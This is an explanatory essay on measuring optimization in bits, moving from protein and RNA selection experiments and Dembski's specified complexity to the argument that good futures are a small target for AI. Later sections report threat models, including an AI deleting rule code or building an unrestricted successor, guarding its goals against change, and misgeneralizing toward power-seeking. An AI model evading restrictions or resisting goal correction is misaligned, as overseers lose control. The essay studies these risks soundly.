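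### Random proteins and RNA

In 2001, Szostak and Anthony Keefe tested how rare working proteins are. They made trillions of random proteins, each a chain of 80 amino acids, and attached each one to the RNA that encoded it so that they could copy and read the successful ones. They passed the proteins through a column containing ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and kept those that stuck. Brem (2001), in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*, reports that 6.2% of the library bound to the column after eight rounds of selection and copying. The binders did not resemble any known protein.

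Keefe and Szostak estimated that about one random protein in 10¹¹ binds ATP, which corresponds to 36.5 bits. Szostak gave the same figure in *Close to a miracle*, an article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, and added, "Getting function from randomness is hard." Such proteins are rare only as a fraction of the total. There are about 10¹⁰⁴ possible chains of 80 amino acids, so at that rate about 10⁹³ of them would bind ATP.

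Brem pointed out that the early binders seemed to use their attached RNA to hold the ATP, so proteins that bind ATP on their own may be rarer than estimated. The estimate also comes from only one function, and proteins that perform another could be much easier or harder to find.

Published estimates of how rare functional proteins are differ enormously. The Panda's Thumb (2020), a blog that defends evolution against creationism, compares two of them. Douglas Axe, a molecular biologist whose work creationists often cite, estimated that one sequence in 10⁷⁷ is functional, or 256 bits. Experiments on gene fusion, which joins parts of existing genes, found functional proteins at a rate of one in 330,000, or 18 bits. The blog presents this as a contradiction of 72 orders of magnitude. Part of the gap comes from the base distribution, since joining parts that natural selection has already shaped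 is very different from drawing amino acids at random. The fusion result therefore doesn't show that Axe was wrong about random sequences, but if new proteins often arise by fusion, his number is a poor guide to how often evolution finds them.

The choice of library can matter even within one laboratory. *Comparison of the Frequency of Functional SH3 Domains* describes an experiment in which researchers varied 28 positions in a small protein module that binds to other proteins. They used two libraries, each with a different restricted set of amino acids. The share of working sequences had risen in one library after three rounds of selection, but had not risen in the other after five.

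Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues (2004), in *Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures*, measured how many bits better performance requires. They compared eleven RNA structures that bind GTP, a close relative of ATP. They used selection to find variants of each structure that still worked, which showed them which positions could change. Specifying a position takes 2 bits if it must hold one particular unit and none if it can hold any of the four.

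Each tenfold improvement in binding required about ten more bits, equivalent to fixing five more positions, and made a structure about 1,000 times rarer among random sequences. The tightest binder bound GTP almost 900 times as tightly as the weakest, so by this trend it should be nearly a billion times rarer. The team found a similar relationship in two RNAs that join other RNA strands, though two molecules are weak evidence for a general rule.

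In *Solution structure of an informationally complex high-affinity RNA aptamer to GTP*, Carothers, Davis and colleagues worked out the shape of one tight binder and found that the extra bits mostly stabilize the RNA's own fold rather than directly strengthening its grip on the GTP. The molecule takes about 45 bits to specify, against 35 for an RNA that binds ATP, and it holds its target 80 times as tightly. Ten more bits came with much more than a tenfold improvement here, so the relation between bits and binding strength isn't exactly the same for different targets.

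The starting library also affected which structures turned up. In *In Vitro Selection of Functional Oligonucleotides and the Origins of Biochemical Activity*, Carothers and Szostak (2006) explain that half of the library's 5 × 10¹⁴ sequences were completely random, while the other half had a short, stable loop built into the middle. Six of the seven tightest binders came from the half with the loop. They estimate that the loop made tight binders 250 to 1,000 times as likely to appear. The same molecule would therefore score 8 to 10 bits less against the partly designed library than against the random one, because the designers supplied those bits in advance.

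Several of the structures were so complex that a library of this size was very unlikely to contain them. Carothers and Szostak suggest that a great many complex structures bind GTP, so any particular one will probably be missing but a few will turn up. The number of bits needed to specify one structure therefore exceeds the functional information for binding GTP, because the target region contains every structure that binds it.

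### How selection accumulates bits

A breeder who keeps the best half of a population applies one bit of selection, and one who keeps the best eighth applies three. Keefe and Szostak estimated that ATP binders rose from one in 10¹¹ to 6.2% of the library in eight rounds of selection. That is a six-billion-fold increase, or about four bits per round.

Those eight rounds could only find proteins that were already in the library. Going further requires new variation, so Keefe and Szostak introduced mutations and selected again, which raised the proportion of binding proteins to 34%. If each round produces new variants and gains one bit, a hundred rounds can reach a result that blind sampling would match once in 10³⁰ tries. This requires partial improvements to bring some reward, like the lights beside the switches of the combination lock.

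Yudkowsky's November 2007 post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* estimated how fast natural selection accumulates bits. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection exerts 3 bits. He put mammals at about 1 bit per generation and argued that the whole gene pool has to share it, so a mutation that gives its carriers 50% more offspring leaves less selection available for a mutation that gives 1% more.

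Yudkowsky then used the limit to estimate how much information a genome can hold. Most mutations that matter are harmful, and selection has to remove them as fast as copying errors introduce them. He argued that removing each mutation takes one death, however mild the mutation is. A mutation with a 0.01% chance of killing its carrier spreads to about 10,000 carriers before it kills one. Mammals make about one copying error per 100 million DNA bases per generation, so he concluded that 1 bit of selection could maintain only about 100 million meaningful bases, out of the 3 billion in the human genome. At 2 bits each, those 100 million bases hold 25 megabytes.

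Yudkowsky's own simulation produced results that didn't match his calculation. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, rewrote the program and found that the sustainable amount of information grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate would quadruple the amount. Yudkowsky added a warning to the post and asked readers not to cite his calculation.

A summary on the wiki of LessWrong, the forum that now hosts his posts, explains the flaw. Even if every harmful mutation causes one death, a single death can remove many mutations, because the individuals that die tend to carry more of them than average. Suppose all 3 billion bases mattered, so that each child had about 30 new harmful mutations. If mating is random and the worse half of the population dies each generation, the average individual ends up with about 1,400 harmful mutations, with a standard deviation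 of about 38. The better half then carries about 30 fewer than average, which is enough to cancel the new ones.

Mating can also break the limit of one bit per generation. Suppose 10,000 genes each come in a better and a worse version, equally common at first, and an individual's fitness is its number of better versions. The average fitness is 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, and the best half averages about 5,040. If mating shuffles the genes completely, the children of that half also average 5,040 but are again spread out by about 50, so selection can repeat the gain. After ten generations the average is about 5,400, which fewer than one individual in 10¹⁵ would have reached in the original population. Ten halvings have gained about 50 bits. Without mating or mutation, they could have isolated only the best 1 in 1,024, a gain of 10 bits.

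These examples assume that the least fit are exactly the ones that die, and that a gene contributes the same amount whatever other genes accompany it. Real populations depart from both assumptions. Yudkowsky still thought that about one bit per generation fitted the history of life, since species don't visibly gain thousands of bits at a time. He withdrew only his own calculated bound, and continued to endorse older arguments by biologists such as George Williams that genomes have some limit.

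### The rabbit in the box

When Yudkowsky presented his measure to general audiences, someone usually asked whether it was the same as the creationists' argument that shaking a box of atoms is astonishingly unlikely to produce a working rabbit. In *Optimization*, he agreed about the odds but wrote that the creationists' mistake is to overlook natural selection, which keeps useful chance mutations and builds on them over a few billion years to produce a rabbit. A rabbit's enormous number of bits is a good reason to think that some optimization process produced it, and natural selection is such a process.

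William Dembski, an American mathematician and philosopher, developed the most formal version of the opposing argument, which he called "specified complexity". He wanted a test that would detect design by an intelligent being. In its 2005 form, the score is

χ = −log₂(10¹²⁰ × φ × P(T|H))

where T is a pattern that an event matches and P(T|H) is the probability of matching it under a chance hypothesis H. The number φ counts the patterns that are at least as simple to describe as T, so an observer can't inflate the score by inventing an elaborate pattern after seeing the result. The factor of 10¹²⁰ is an estimate of how many elementary computing operations the observable universe could have performed, and allows for all the chances an event has had to occur. If χ is greater than 1, Dembski infers design.

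Suppose a coin lands heads 500 times in a row, and a million patterns are as simple as "all heads". With a fair coin as the chance hypothesis, the improbability is 500 bits. Subtracting 399 bits for the universe's opportunities and 20 for the million patterns leaves χ at about 81. But if the coin has two heads, P(T|H) is 1 and χ is about −419.

Critics mainly object that Dembski's case against evolution uses the wrong chance hypothesis. He estimated the probability that the parts of a bacterium's flagellum, the whip-like tail it swims with, would come together at random, but biologists think the flagellum evolved. Wesley Elsberry and Jeffrey Shallit also found his method inconsistent, because he sometimes calculated a probability from how an event came about and sometimes treated all possible outcomes as equally likely.

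Dembski replied that H should take account of Darwinian mechanisms as well as pure chance. This answers the objection in principle but makes the test almost impossible to apply, because nobody can calculate the probability that natural selection would produce a flagellum over hundreds of millions of years. Anyone who could show that this probability was tiny would already have a powerful argument against evolution, and the formula would add little. Dembski relied on a separate argument that some biological systems stop working if they lose any part, and so could not have evolved step by step. Biologists answer that parts can change function as a system evolves, and that a part that was at first only helpful can later become essential.

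The same reply applies to Axe's estimate, even if it is exactly right. If one sequence in 10⁷⁷ works, someone drawing sequences at random should expect to draw about 10⁷⁷ of them before finding one that does. We can't use that fraction to estimate the chances of a process that starts from a sequence that half works and keeps the improvements. A small target region shows only how unlikely blind sampling is to succeed. Whether AI training resembles cumulative selection is a separate question.

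Selection may not reach a target that exists, because a working sequence may have no working neighbours or the route to it may take too long. *Identifying the limits of protein evolution* (2026) describes simulations of how far proteins can diverge from a common ancestor. Isakova, one of the researchers, concluded that there wasn't enough time for mutations of a single first sequence to produce the varied proteins of the last universal common ancestor, from which all living things descend. She thinks small pieces of DNA must have recombined into molecules that encoded very different proteins. Recombination makes distant working sequences much quicker to reach, though it doesn't change what fraction of all possible sequences work.

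## How the measure became a claim about AI and human values

The small-target claim is that futures good by human values fill a tiny part of the space an AI might steer into. Nobody can sample futures at random, as Keefe and Szostak sampled proteins, and count the good ones. The claim came from a series of essays, and Yudkowsky had worked out several parts of it before he published a way to measure optimization in bits.

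### Targets before bits

In his 2004 essay on what a benevolent AI should aim at, Yudkowsky compared building one with "the easier problem of wiping out the human species". He thought people could cause extinction just by searching the space of AI designs for a few things that work and combining them into a system that improves itself, without understanding why the parts work. Even a system that reliably keeps the same goal as it improves doesn't help if its programmers have misunderstood the goal they gave it. For example, an AI trained to make humans smile might acquire a goal it could satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

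Yudkowsky (2006) built the argument around targets in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a 2008 book on global catastrophes. He defined an optimization process as a system that "hits small targets in large search spaces", and explained it with the Corolla and the drive to the airport. The target is the region of the future that the process steers into.

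By this definition, every powerful optimization process hits a small target, whatever its goal. An AI that turned the solar system into paperclips would hit one too, because almost no arrangement of those atoms consists of paperclips. The definition doesn't specify what fraction of possible outcomes is good for people.

Yudkowsky's chapter also describes a space of all possible minds, in which humans are a tiny circle inside a slightly larger circle of biological life. This space sits within a still larger space of optimization processes, which includes natural selection. He thought two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia, so it makes little sense to ask what "AIs" in general will want. Instead, people have to pick one optimization process and be able to show that its effects will be good.

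He urged readers not to look for reasons why a generic optimization process would be friendly. Before the 1960s, many biologists expected natural selection to produce results that humans would consider nice, and they invented elaborate reasons why it would. They were disappointed, because natural selection does not work toward such results.

The chapter contains one calculation that we could easily convert into bits. If an adaptation needs ten genes, and each is present in half the population independently of the others, only 1 organism in 1,024 has all ten. Yudkowsky used this to explain why complex adaptations are universal within a species, and therefore why humans are so alike and so bad at imagining other minds. He did not calculate what fraction of possible futures people would accept.

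### From "some minds" to "almost nothing of worth"

Yudkowsky introduced the measure in bits in *Optimization* in September 2008, but he made only a weak claim about values in that post. He pointed out that people use the word "good" both for things they want for their own sake and for things that help them get something else. Powerful optimizers may agree about the second kind and still rank final outcomes differently. If we found flexible superconducting cables in alien machinery, we could tell that they carried electricity superbly without knowing what the aliens used it for. He concluded that some possible minds would steer the future into regions that are not good, but he did not estimate how many.

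The post's epigraph, Richard Dawkins's remark that there are vastly more ways of being dead than of being alive, suggests something stronger. The remark is about proportions, but it concerns arrangements of living matter, not the goals of minds.

Yudkowsky made the strong claim in *Value is Fragile* in January 2009. He wrote that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goal system shaping it inherits from human morals reliably and in detail. He considered this the statement that relied most on his earlier writing. A full defence would include about three quarters of his Overcoming Bias posts, so he mostly gave the conclusion and a few examples.

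For example, a mind that had nearly all of human morality but never got bored of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Yudkowsky thought that the vast majority of possible minds that maximize expected utility would behave this way, because they would explore only as much as it helped them find something better. A person like this would try enough restaurants to find the best one and then eat there every night. Humans also want some novelty for its own sake, which he saw as an accident of evolution.

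In another example, a mind knows which feelings people enjoy but not that the feelings should be about anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. He also imagined the reverse, an AI that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He said he didn't know whether this was possible.

Yudkowsky wrote that more than one possible "single blow" would destroy all value, but that not every blow would. He also didn't want the future to resemble the present. He pictured a good future as a galaxy full of strange beings who trade unimaginable goods and live lives he could never understand. Good futures may therefore vary enormously and still be a tiny share of all possible futures, like the proteins that bind ATP.

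### Complexity and fragility

Two separate theses came out of this writing. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* defines the complexity thesis as the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so we can't compress them into a few simple rules. The fragility thesis is that if even a small piece of those rules went missing, most of us might find the resulting future unacceptable. LessWrong compares this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine out of ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

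A phone number also shows that a fragile target can be simple. Ten digits take only about 33 bits to write down, yet changing any one of them gives a wrong number. A long novel takes millions of bits, but a misprint does it little harm. The argument about AI therefore needs both theses. Complexity makes it likely that people will leave something out when they try to specify their values, and fragility makes the omission serious.

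An older LessWrong Wiki entry, *Complexity of value*, argues that because human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, a random general AI is highly unlikely to maximize them. If coin flips wrote the program that contains an AI's goal, any particular 1,000-bit program would come up once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts. But this is the probability of one exact program, and the target region would contain every goal whose results people would accept.

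*Complexity of value*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that carried many articles on AI alignment, uses the same thesis to make a different argument, about how training generalizes. Finding the truth seems to have a simple core. Human brains evolved among hunter-gatherers and still worked out general relativity, so an AI that learns to answer many kinds of factual question correctly will probably answer new kinds correctly too. According to the thesis, doing good has no such core, so an AI trained to act well on problems A, B and C may still act badly on a very different problem D. This argument doesn't depend on drawing a mind at random.

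The complexity of human values doesn't rule out every short instruction to an AI. LessWrong also puts the thesis as "There's no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences". A "meta" solution would be an instruction to find out what people value and act on it, which could be much shorter than a list of the values themselves. Yudkowsky (2011) recommended something like this in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*. He argued that the problem of building a friendly AI has a solution, though not a simple one, and that a wise strategy would have the AI learn human values in detail and then refine them through reflection. The longer version of the paper is titled "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures".

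### The obedient genie

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) tried to support the complexity thesis with moral philosophy and psychology. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Luke Muehlhauser then ran. They used "optimization power" to mean the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. This definition is close to Shane Legg's account of intelligence and doesn't involve bits.

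One thought experiment involves an all-powerful genie that will return in fifty years, ask for a set of moral principles, and enforce them literally throughout the universe forever. If we tell it to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience. If we tell it to minimize human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If we tell it to satisfy people's desires, it may rewire us to want only to lie quietly on the ground, since that is easier than building a utopia for people who want conflicting things.

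Each moral theory here is a possible goal, and the test is whether we would accept the world it leads to. Muehlhauser and Helm conceded that they couldn't show that every theory fails. They left out many, including virtue ethics and most versions of Kant's theory, and invited readers to test these. Their examples make it plausible that a simple goal will go wrong, but don't show what share of all goals would.

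The psychological evidence concerns how poorly people know their own values. In one experiment, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give some of the men the photograph they had rejected. Few of these men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred that face. This is good evidence that we can't specify values by asking people for their reasons, but it doesn't show that few outcomes would satisfy them, because someone who can't explain a choice may still be easy to please.

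Muehlhauser and Helm also hoped that people's values might become simpler if people knew more and reflected longer. The right target could then have a shorter description than current human values, although it might be just as fragile.

They cited another chapter from 2012, by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, for the view that making an AI want what we want may be the only lasting solution to the risk. Like their own argument, this view concerns an AI's goals.

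| Work | Terms of the argument | Space it is about |
|---|---|---|
| *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) | Targets | AI designs |
| *Positive and Negative Factor* (drafted 2006) | Targets | Possible futures and possible minds |
| *Optimization* (2008) | Bits and targets | Outcomes |
| *Value is Fragile* (2009) | Parts of human value | Possible minds and their goals |
| *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), abstract | Complexity | AI designs |
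| Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) | Complexity | Possible goals |

None of these texts gives a number for the size of the good region. *Value is Fragile* comes closest when it refers to the "vast majority" of possible minds, but Yudkowsky didn't say how likely each possible mind was. Only *Optimization* uses bits, and it applies them to cars and plans.

### The argument in five steps

Put together in its holders' terms, the argument runs as follows:

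1. A powerful optimization process steers the world into a small region of the possible.
2. Its own preference ordering determines which region that is, however intelligent it may be.
3. Human values have many parts, and losing even one of them can remove most of the value from a future.
4. Few preference orderings therefore lead to a region that people would accept.
5. A good future therefore requires something to aim the process at that region.

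The second step is a reply to people who expect a very intelligent machine to notice that its goal is worthless. Yudkowsky compared them to the artists who drew covers for old science-fiction magazines, on which bug-eyed monsters carried off women in torn dresses. The artists presumably saw attractiveness as a property of the woman and forgot that it depended on who was looking, rather than reasoning that giant insects would be attracted to humans. In the same way, people who find paperclips pointless may expect any sufficiently intelligent mind to agree.

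A related reply is that an AI able to rewrite its own code could give itself better goals. Yudkowsky answered that he wouldn't knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently doesn't want people murdered. Likewise, an AI would judge a proposed change to its goals by the goals it already had. It could also make a mistake while rewriting itself, so he thought it would need a way to verify each change, perhaps by mathematical proof.

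The fourth step moves from outcomes to preference orderings, but a small share of acceptable outcomes doesn't imply a small chance that an AI will prefer one of them. Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and people would accept only one. There are 40,320 ways to rank eight outcomes, and the acceptable one comes first in 5,040 of them. If every ranking is equally likely and the AI always gets its first choice, the chance of a good result is 1 in 8, the same as the acceptable share of outcomes. But if training can produce only eight different rankings, all equally likely, and four of them put the acceptable outcome first, the chance is 1 in 2, though the acceptable share is still 1 in 8. The fourth step therefore also needs some account of how an AI comes to have its goals.

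### Choosing a target instead of limiting a machine

This way of thinking changed what safety was supposed to involve, because it implied that restricting what a dangerous machine can do might not make it safe. If the machine is a powerful optimizer with the wrong target, each restriction is another obstacle for it to get around in reaching the outcome it ranks highest.

Muehlhauser and Helm thought that a sufficiently capable machine would find ways around rules that programmers add separately from its goals. It could delete the code that contains the rules, or build a second machine without them. Putting the rules inside the goals doesn't help much, because programmers then have to define words such as "harm" and "humans" exactly. Defining harm as physical pain, for example, leads to the same problem as maximizing pleasure.

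Yudkowsky made a similar point in a piece published by Econlib (2016). When we block one behaviour, the machine's search may next find a very similar one that we failed to block. For example, a tidying robot might find that the quickest way to clear a room is to throw out everything in it. If we forbid that, it might burn everything instead, because it still ranks plans the same way. Yudkowsky wanted people in the field to think like cryptographers, who trust a code only after others have tried and failed to break it.

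The target framing also separates power from danger. In 2008, Hanson listed factors that might let one competitor dominate the rest, and called an innovation "unfriendly" if it allowed this. In a comment reprinted in the book of their debate, Yudkowsky objected that he used "unfriendly" to describe a mind's final values and behaviour. He said a mind stronger than all others could still be friendly if it didn't go around killing people or telling them what to do. Hanson apologized and reworded the sentence.

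Yudkowsky drew a more hopeful comparison with civil engineering. Engineers can't predict whether an arbitrary structure will carry 30 tons, but they don't have to. They choose a design they understand well enough to predict that it will, and they leave a safety margin. Similarly, people who want a safe AI don't need to know what most possible minds would do, as long as they can design one whose target they understand.

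The case against limits is strongest for a machine that can outthink the people who set them, which is the kind Muehlhauser and Helm assumed. The target framing doesn't make restrictions useless for every AI, because they may work well on a system that can't get around them, whatever its goal is.

### The 2013 conversation

People at the institute came closest to asking for a number in October 2013, at a meeting transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. The participants were Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

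Muehlhauser, not Yudkowsky, asked how much more optimization power it takes to get a friendly AI once people have used enough to get a working general AI. He also asked how many AIs worse than a paperclip maximizer lie close to the friendly ones in the space of possible minds. He raised these questions while explaining why he had switched from strategy research to technical research at the start of the year. He expected to learn the answers by trying to build the systems, not "from a philosopher's chair".

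If we read the first question in bits, the extra optimization needed to find a friendly AI is the base-2 logarithm of one over the share of working AIs that are friendly. Nobody at the meeting suggested a figure, but suppose one design in a million is a working general AI, and one in a thousand of those is friendly. Finding a working AI then takes about 20 bits, and finding a friendly one takes about 10 more. If half of all working AIs were friendly, it would take only one more bit.

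Muehlhauser may have meant skilled design effort rather than bits. He talked about the optimization power that people "put in", which sounds more like Bostrom's use of the term, and he mentioned that he was starting a reading group on a nearly complete draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The two measures could differ greatly, since friendly designs might be a small share of all designs and still be easy to find if engineers knew where to look.

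The five steps leave out the near misses he asks about. A paperclip maximizer destroys everything people value, but an AI with almost the right values might, for example, keep people alive in conditions they would hate. If so, getting closer to the target is not always an improvement, and a project that expected to fall just short might do better to miss by a wide margin.

The others disagreed about when designers had to give a system the right goals. Yudkowsky thought they had to design it to be friendly from the beginning, and was much more pessimistic about adding the right goals to a large existing system. Steinhardt thought it was a matter of degree, and that more technical research on safety would let people add it later in the process. Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because it contained parts, such as a vision system, that nobody had designed with safety in mind.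 Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about such parts, as long as they only supplied information. He worried more about any part that could change the system's own code, because one error there might permanently alter the system's purpose.

He also seemed to think success was close to all or nothing. He said that if designers could really show that a superintelligence had a 90% chance of working, a little more effort would probably get them to 99.99999%. He didn't believe statistical testing could get them even to 90%, because a superintelligence would operate in conditions very different from the tests.

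### The 2025 restatement

By 2025, companies were training large AI systems on data rather than writing their goals by hand. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published that year, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that training gives developers only loose control over the goals an AI ends up with. They expected a superintelligent AI to have strange preferences, and they thought it very unlikely that a world full of flourishing people would satisfy those preferences best.

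In *Losing the Future*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the suspicion that protecting humanity means selfishly putting today's minds ahead of future ones. They reply that the AI industry is making it uncertain whether any life, awareness or happiness will exist again. They add that even in an optimistic case where AIs come to value happiness, much of what people care about could disappear, because galaxies full of nearly identical tiny minds would lack everything humans value besides consciousness and happiness. This is the fragility thesis of 2009, and the outcome resembles what Muehlhauser and Helm's genie produces when told to maximize pleasure.

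Soares had defended the same position in an earlier post, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He wrote that he would be thrilled if AIs cared about sentient beings everywhere, however alien, and about those beings getting what they want. But he didn't think AI development was on track to produce such AIs.

The restatement keeps the older wiki entry's conclusion but applies it to a trained mind instead of a random one. Whether the conclusion holds therefore depends on which goals training tends to produce, which can't be determined by counting all possible minds.

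## Does the measure show that the target is small?

Suppose there are N possible futures, all equally likely without optimization, and we rank them from worst to best with no ties. The best one scores log₂ N bits, because only one future in N is at least that good. A future at the bottom edge of the top tenth scores 3.3 bits, and one in the middle scores 1 bit. These scores don't depend on what people value. They would be the same if we ranked the futures by human happiness, by the number of paperclips in them, or alphabetically by description.

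### Where the line goes

The small-target claim is about the share of futures that people would accept, so someone has to decide where in the ranking the acceptable futures begin. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky measured improbability "relative to a measure and a preference ordering", and neither of these sets that threshold. Suppose two people rank all futures identically, but one would accept any future in the top half and the other only those in the top trillionth. The target is 1 bit for the first person and about 40 bits for the second, even though their rankings are the same. Someone who calls good futures a 40-bit target has therefore already decided that about one future in a trillion is good, and is expressing that share in bits.

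Real preferences contain ties, which can seem to determine where the target begins. If people regard all futures in which everyone is dead as equally bad, and these make up all but a billionth of the total, any better future scores at least about 30 bits. This large score does depend on what people value, but we could calculate it only by assuming the share of futures that are better than extinction, which is much of what the argument was supposed to establish.

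Using utilities doesn't remove the problem either. We might call a future acceptable if it is worth at least half as much as the best one. If the utilities of the 2¹⁰⁰ futures rise in equal steps from zero, about half of them are acceptable, and the target is about 1 bit. If each future is worth twice as much as the one below it, only the top two are acceptable, and the target is 99 bits. The ranking is the same in both cases. *Value is Fragile* in effect claims that human utilities are more like the doubling series, with almost all the value in a tiny fraction of futures at the top, and this claim needs evidence about human values.

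### Fifty features

One way to support the claim that the target is small is to break a good future into parts. Suppose a future is good only if it has 50 features, such as that people are alive, that their experiences are about something real, and that people don't repeat the same day forever. If each feature has a 1/4 chance of turning out right, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 50 is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so hitting the target takes 100 bits of optimization.

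This number depends heavily on the assumptions. If any 40 of the 50 features are enough, it falls to about 51 bits. It drops by 33 bits because there are about ten billion ways to choose which ten features go wrong, and by another 16 because those ten no longer have to go right. If a single cause determines all 50 features together and has a 1/4 chance of making them all go right, the target is only 2 bits, even though a good future still needs every feature.

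| What a good future requires | Bits |
|---|---|
| All 50 features, each with an independent chance of 1/4 | 100 |
| Any 40 of them | 51 |
| Any 25 of them | 13 |
| All 50, but ten separate causes fix five each | 20 |
| All 50, but one cause fixes them all | 2 |
| All 50, each with an independent chance of 9/10 | 7.6 |

A long list of features is therefore not enough to make a target small. The fragility claim is that a good future needs all or nearly all of the features at once. To conclude that the target is tiny, we also have to assume that the features go right or wrong independently, and that each is fairly unlikely to go right.

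Even slight doubt about independence greatly reduces the number of bits. Suppose we are 99% sure that the features are independent, but allow a 1% chance that a single cause determines them all. The overall chance of a good future is then about 1 in 400, or 8.6 bits, and almost all of that chance comes from the case with a common cause. Defending the figure of 100 bits therefore requires near certainty that no common cause exists.

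A common cause can also make things worse. With independent features, a typical future gets 12 or 13 of the 50 right, and the chance of getting none right is less than one in a million. With a single cause, the chance of getting none right is 3/4. Someone who would find a future with 13 features right tolerable should prefer independence.

Evidence about conjunction has to come from people's judgments of futures that lack one thing or another. Yudkowsky's example of a mind that never gets bored and his concession that not every missing piece would destroy all value are both evidence of this kind. Such thought experiments are individually persuasive, but they usually remove one feature completely and permanently, so they are weaker evidence about a future that has slightly too little of several things.

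Evidence about independence has to come from how AIs acquire their goals. If developers train an AI to behave well in one respect, we can check whether its behaviour improves in others.

### Random matter, random goals and trained AIs

The chance of 1/4 for each feature depends on a base distribution. The simplest choice is random arrangements of matter, which Yudkowsky used for the Corolla. Futures that anyone would want are tiny targets by this standard, but so are solar systems full of paperclips. Even if good arrangements outnumbered paperclip arrangements a hundred to one, this should reassure nobody, because an AI that prefers paperclips would still make them.

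We could instead imagine drawing a goal at random, giving it to a powerful optimizer, and asking how often the result would be good. This is closer to the claim in *Value is Fragile* about the "vast majority" of possible minds. To answer, we need to know how to make the random draw, and *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to argue that there is no single right way.

The puzzle is to find how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The chance is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circumference, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. As with the square tiles measured by side or by area, there is no single answer until someone specifies how the random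 choice is made, and the post argues that the same is true of a random goal.

A commenter replied that this only moves the problem up a level, because good goals are rare under almost any description of the space of goals unless somebody deliberately builds human values into it. He imagined every possible setting of the internal numbers in an enormous neural network. Some fraction of the settings would produce a superintelligence, and he expected a vanishingly small fraction of those to be friendly. The reply is reasonable for random goals, because the three answers about the chord differ by a factor of two at most, whereas the commenter was talking about thousands of orders of magnitude.

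The post's author answered with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, and most would produce a blob of brain or something like it. Yet most animals that evolved to be this intelligent have legs, because the process that produced their brains also favoured moving about. He thinks nobody knows how hard it is to set up a process that favours "don't kill us" in the same way.

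The remaining distribution covers the AIs that companies actually train, on human text and human feedback. To conclude that we should expect a bad future from these AIs, someone needs the chance of a good result given that training, which the other two distributions can't provide. The commenter seems to agree, because he made a separate guess for each stage. He put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹, which is about 33,000 bits. For one built from a model that has learned to predict human text, he guessed roughly 20%, or 2.3 bits. After further training to make it behave well, he guessed perhaps 50%, or 1 bit. He said these were the first numbers to come into his head, and a 50% chance of catastrophe is not reassuring. But the target was the same in all three guesses, and nearly all of its 33,000 bits disappeared when he changed the base distribution.

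### Where the information would come from

The small-target claim can be true even if nobody draws goals at random. By the relative-entropy bound, reliably hitting a rare target requires a large shift in the probabilities, and something has to determine the direction of that shift. If good goals are rare among all goals, something about training has to favour them. This is the best defence of the claim because it replaces a count of possible minds with a question about what training favours.

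A hundred bits fit into 13 bytes, and even the commenter's 33,000 bits fill only about two pages of text, so the amount of information is not the difficulty. Companies train AIs on countless arguments, novels, court judgments and complaints in which people reveal what they care about. Defenders doubt that the right part of this information will determine what the AI wants.

An AI could, for example, learn a great deal about human values because this helps it predict people, and still pursue something else. A commenter on *Optimization* worried about a related problem in 2008. He had once thought that an AI might work out what is right just by looking for a simple utility function behind human behaviour, but he gradually came to believe that it would also need some instructions about where to look in humans. One reason was that an observer can't easily tell what people want for its own sake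 from what they want as a means to something else.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* describes an asymmetry between being capable and having good goals. Intelligence is useful for almost any task, so developers can train an AI on many different kinds of data and still get a clever one. A clever AI also tends to notice when it is being stupid, because its plans fail, and it can then correct itself. A bad goal doesn't produce such failures, because an AI that wants the wrong thing and gets it has no reason to think anything went wrong.

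Training data may also fit more than one goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to its old location. Both "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had earned full reward in training. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats this as one step on a possible route to an AI that seeks power. Which goal the AI learns depends on its inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. DeepMind was more uncertain about this step than any other, and thought the whole route could be anything from "very unlikely to plausible" depending on it.

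*You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that training can go wrong even when only one goal fits the data perfectly. The paper draws on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how a learner trades accuracy against simplicity. Roughly, an ideal Bayesian learner favors the solution with the lowest sum of total error on the data and a penalty for complexity. The total error grows with the number of examples, but the penalty grows only with its logarithm.

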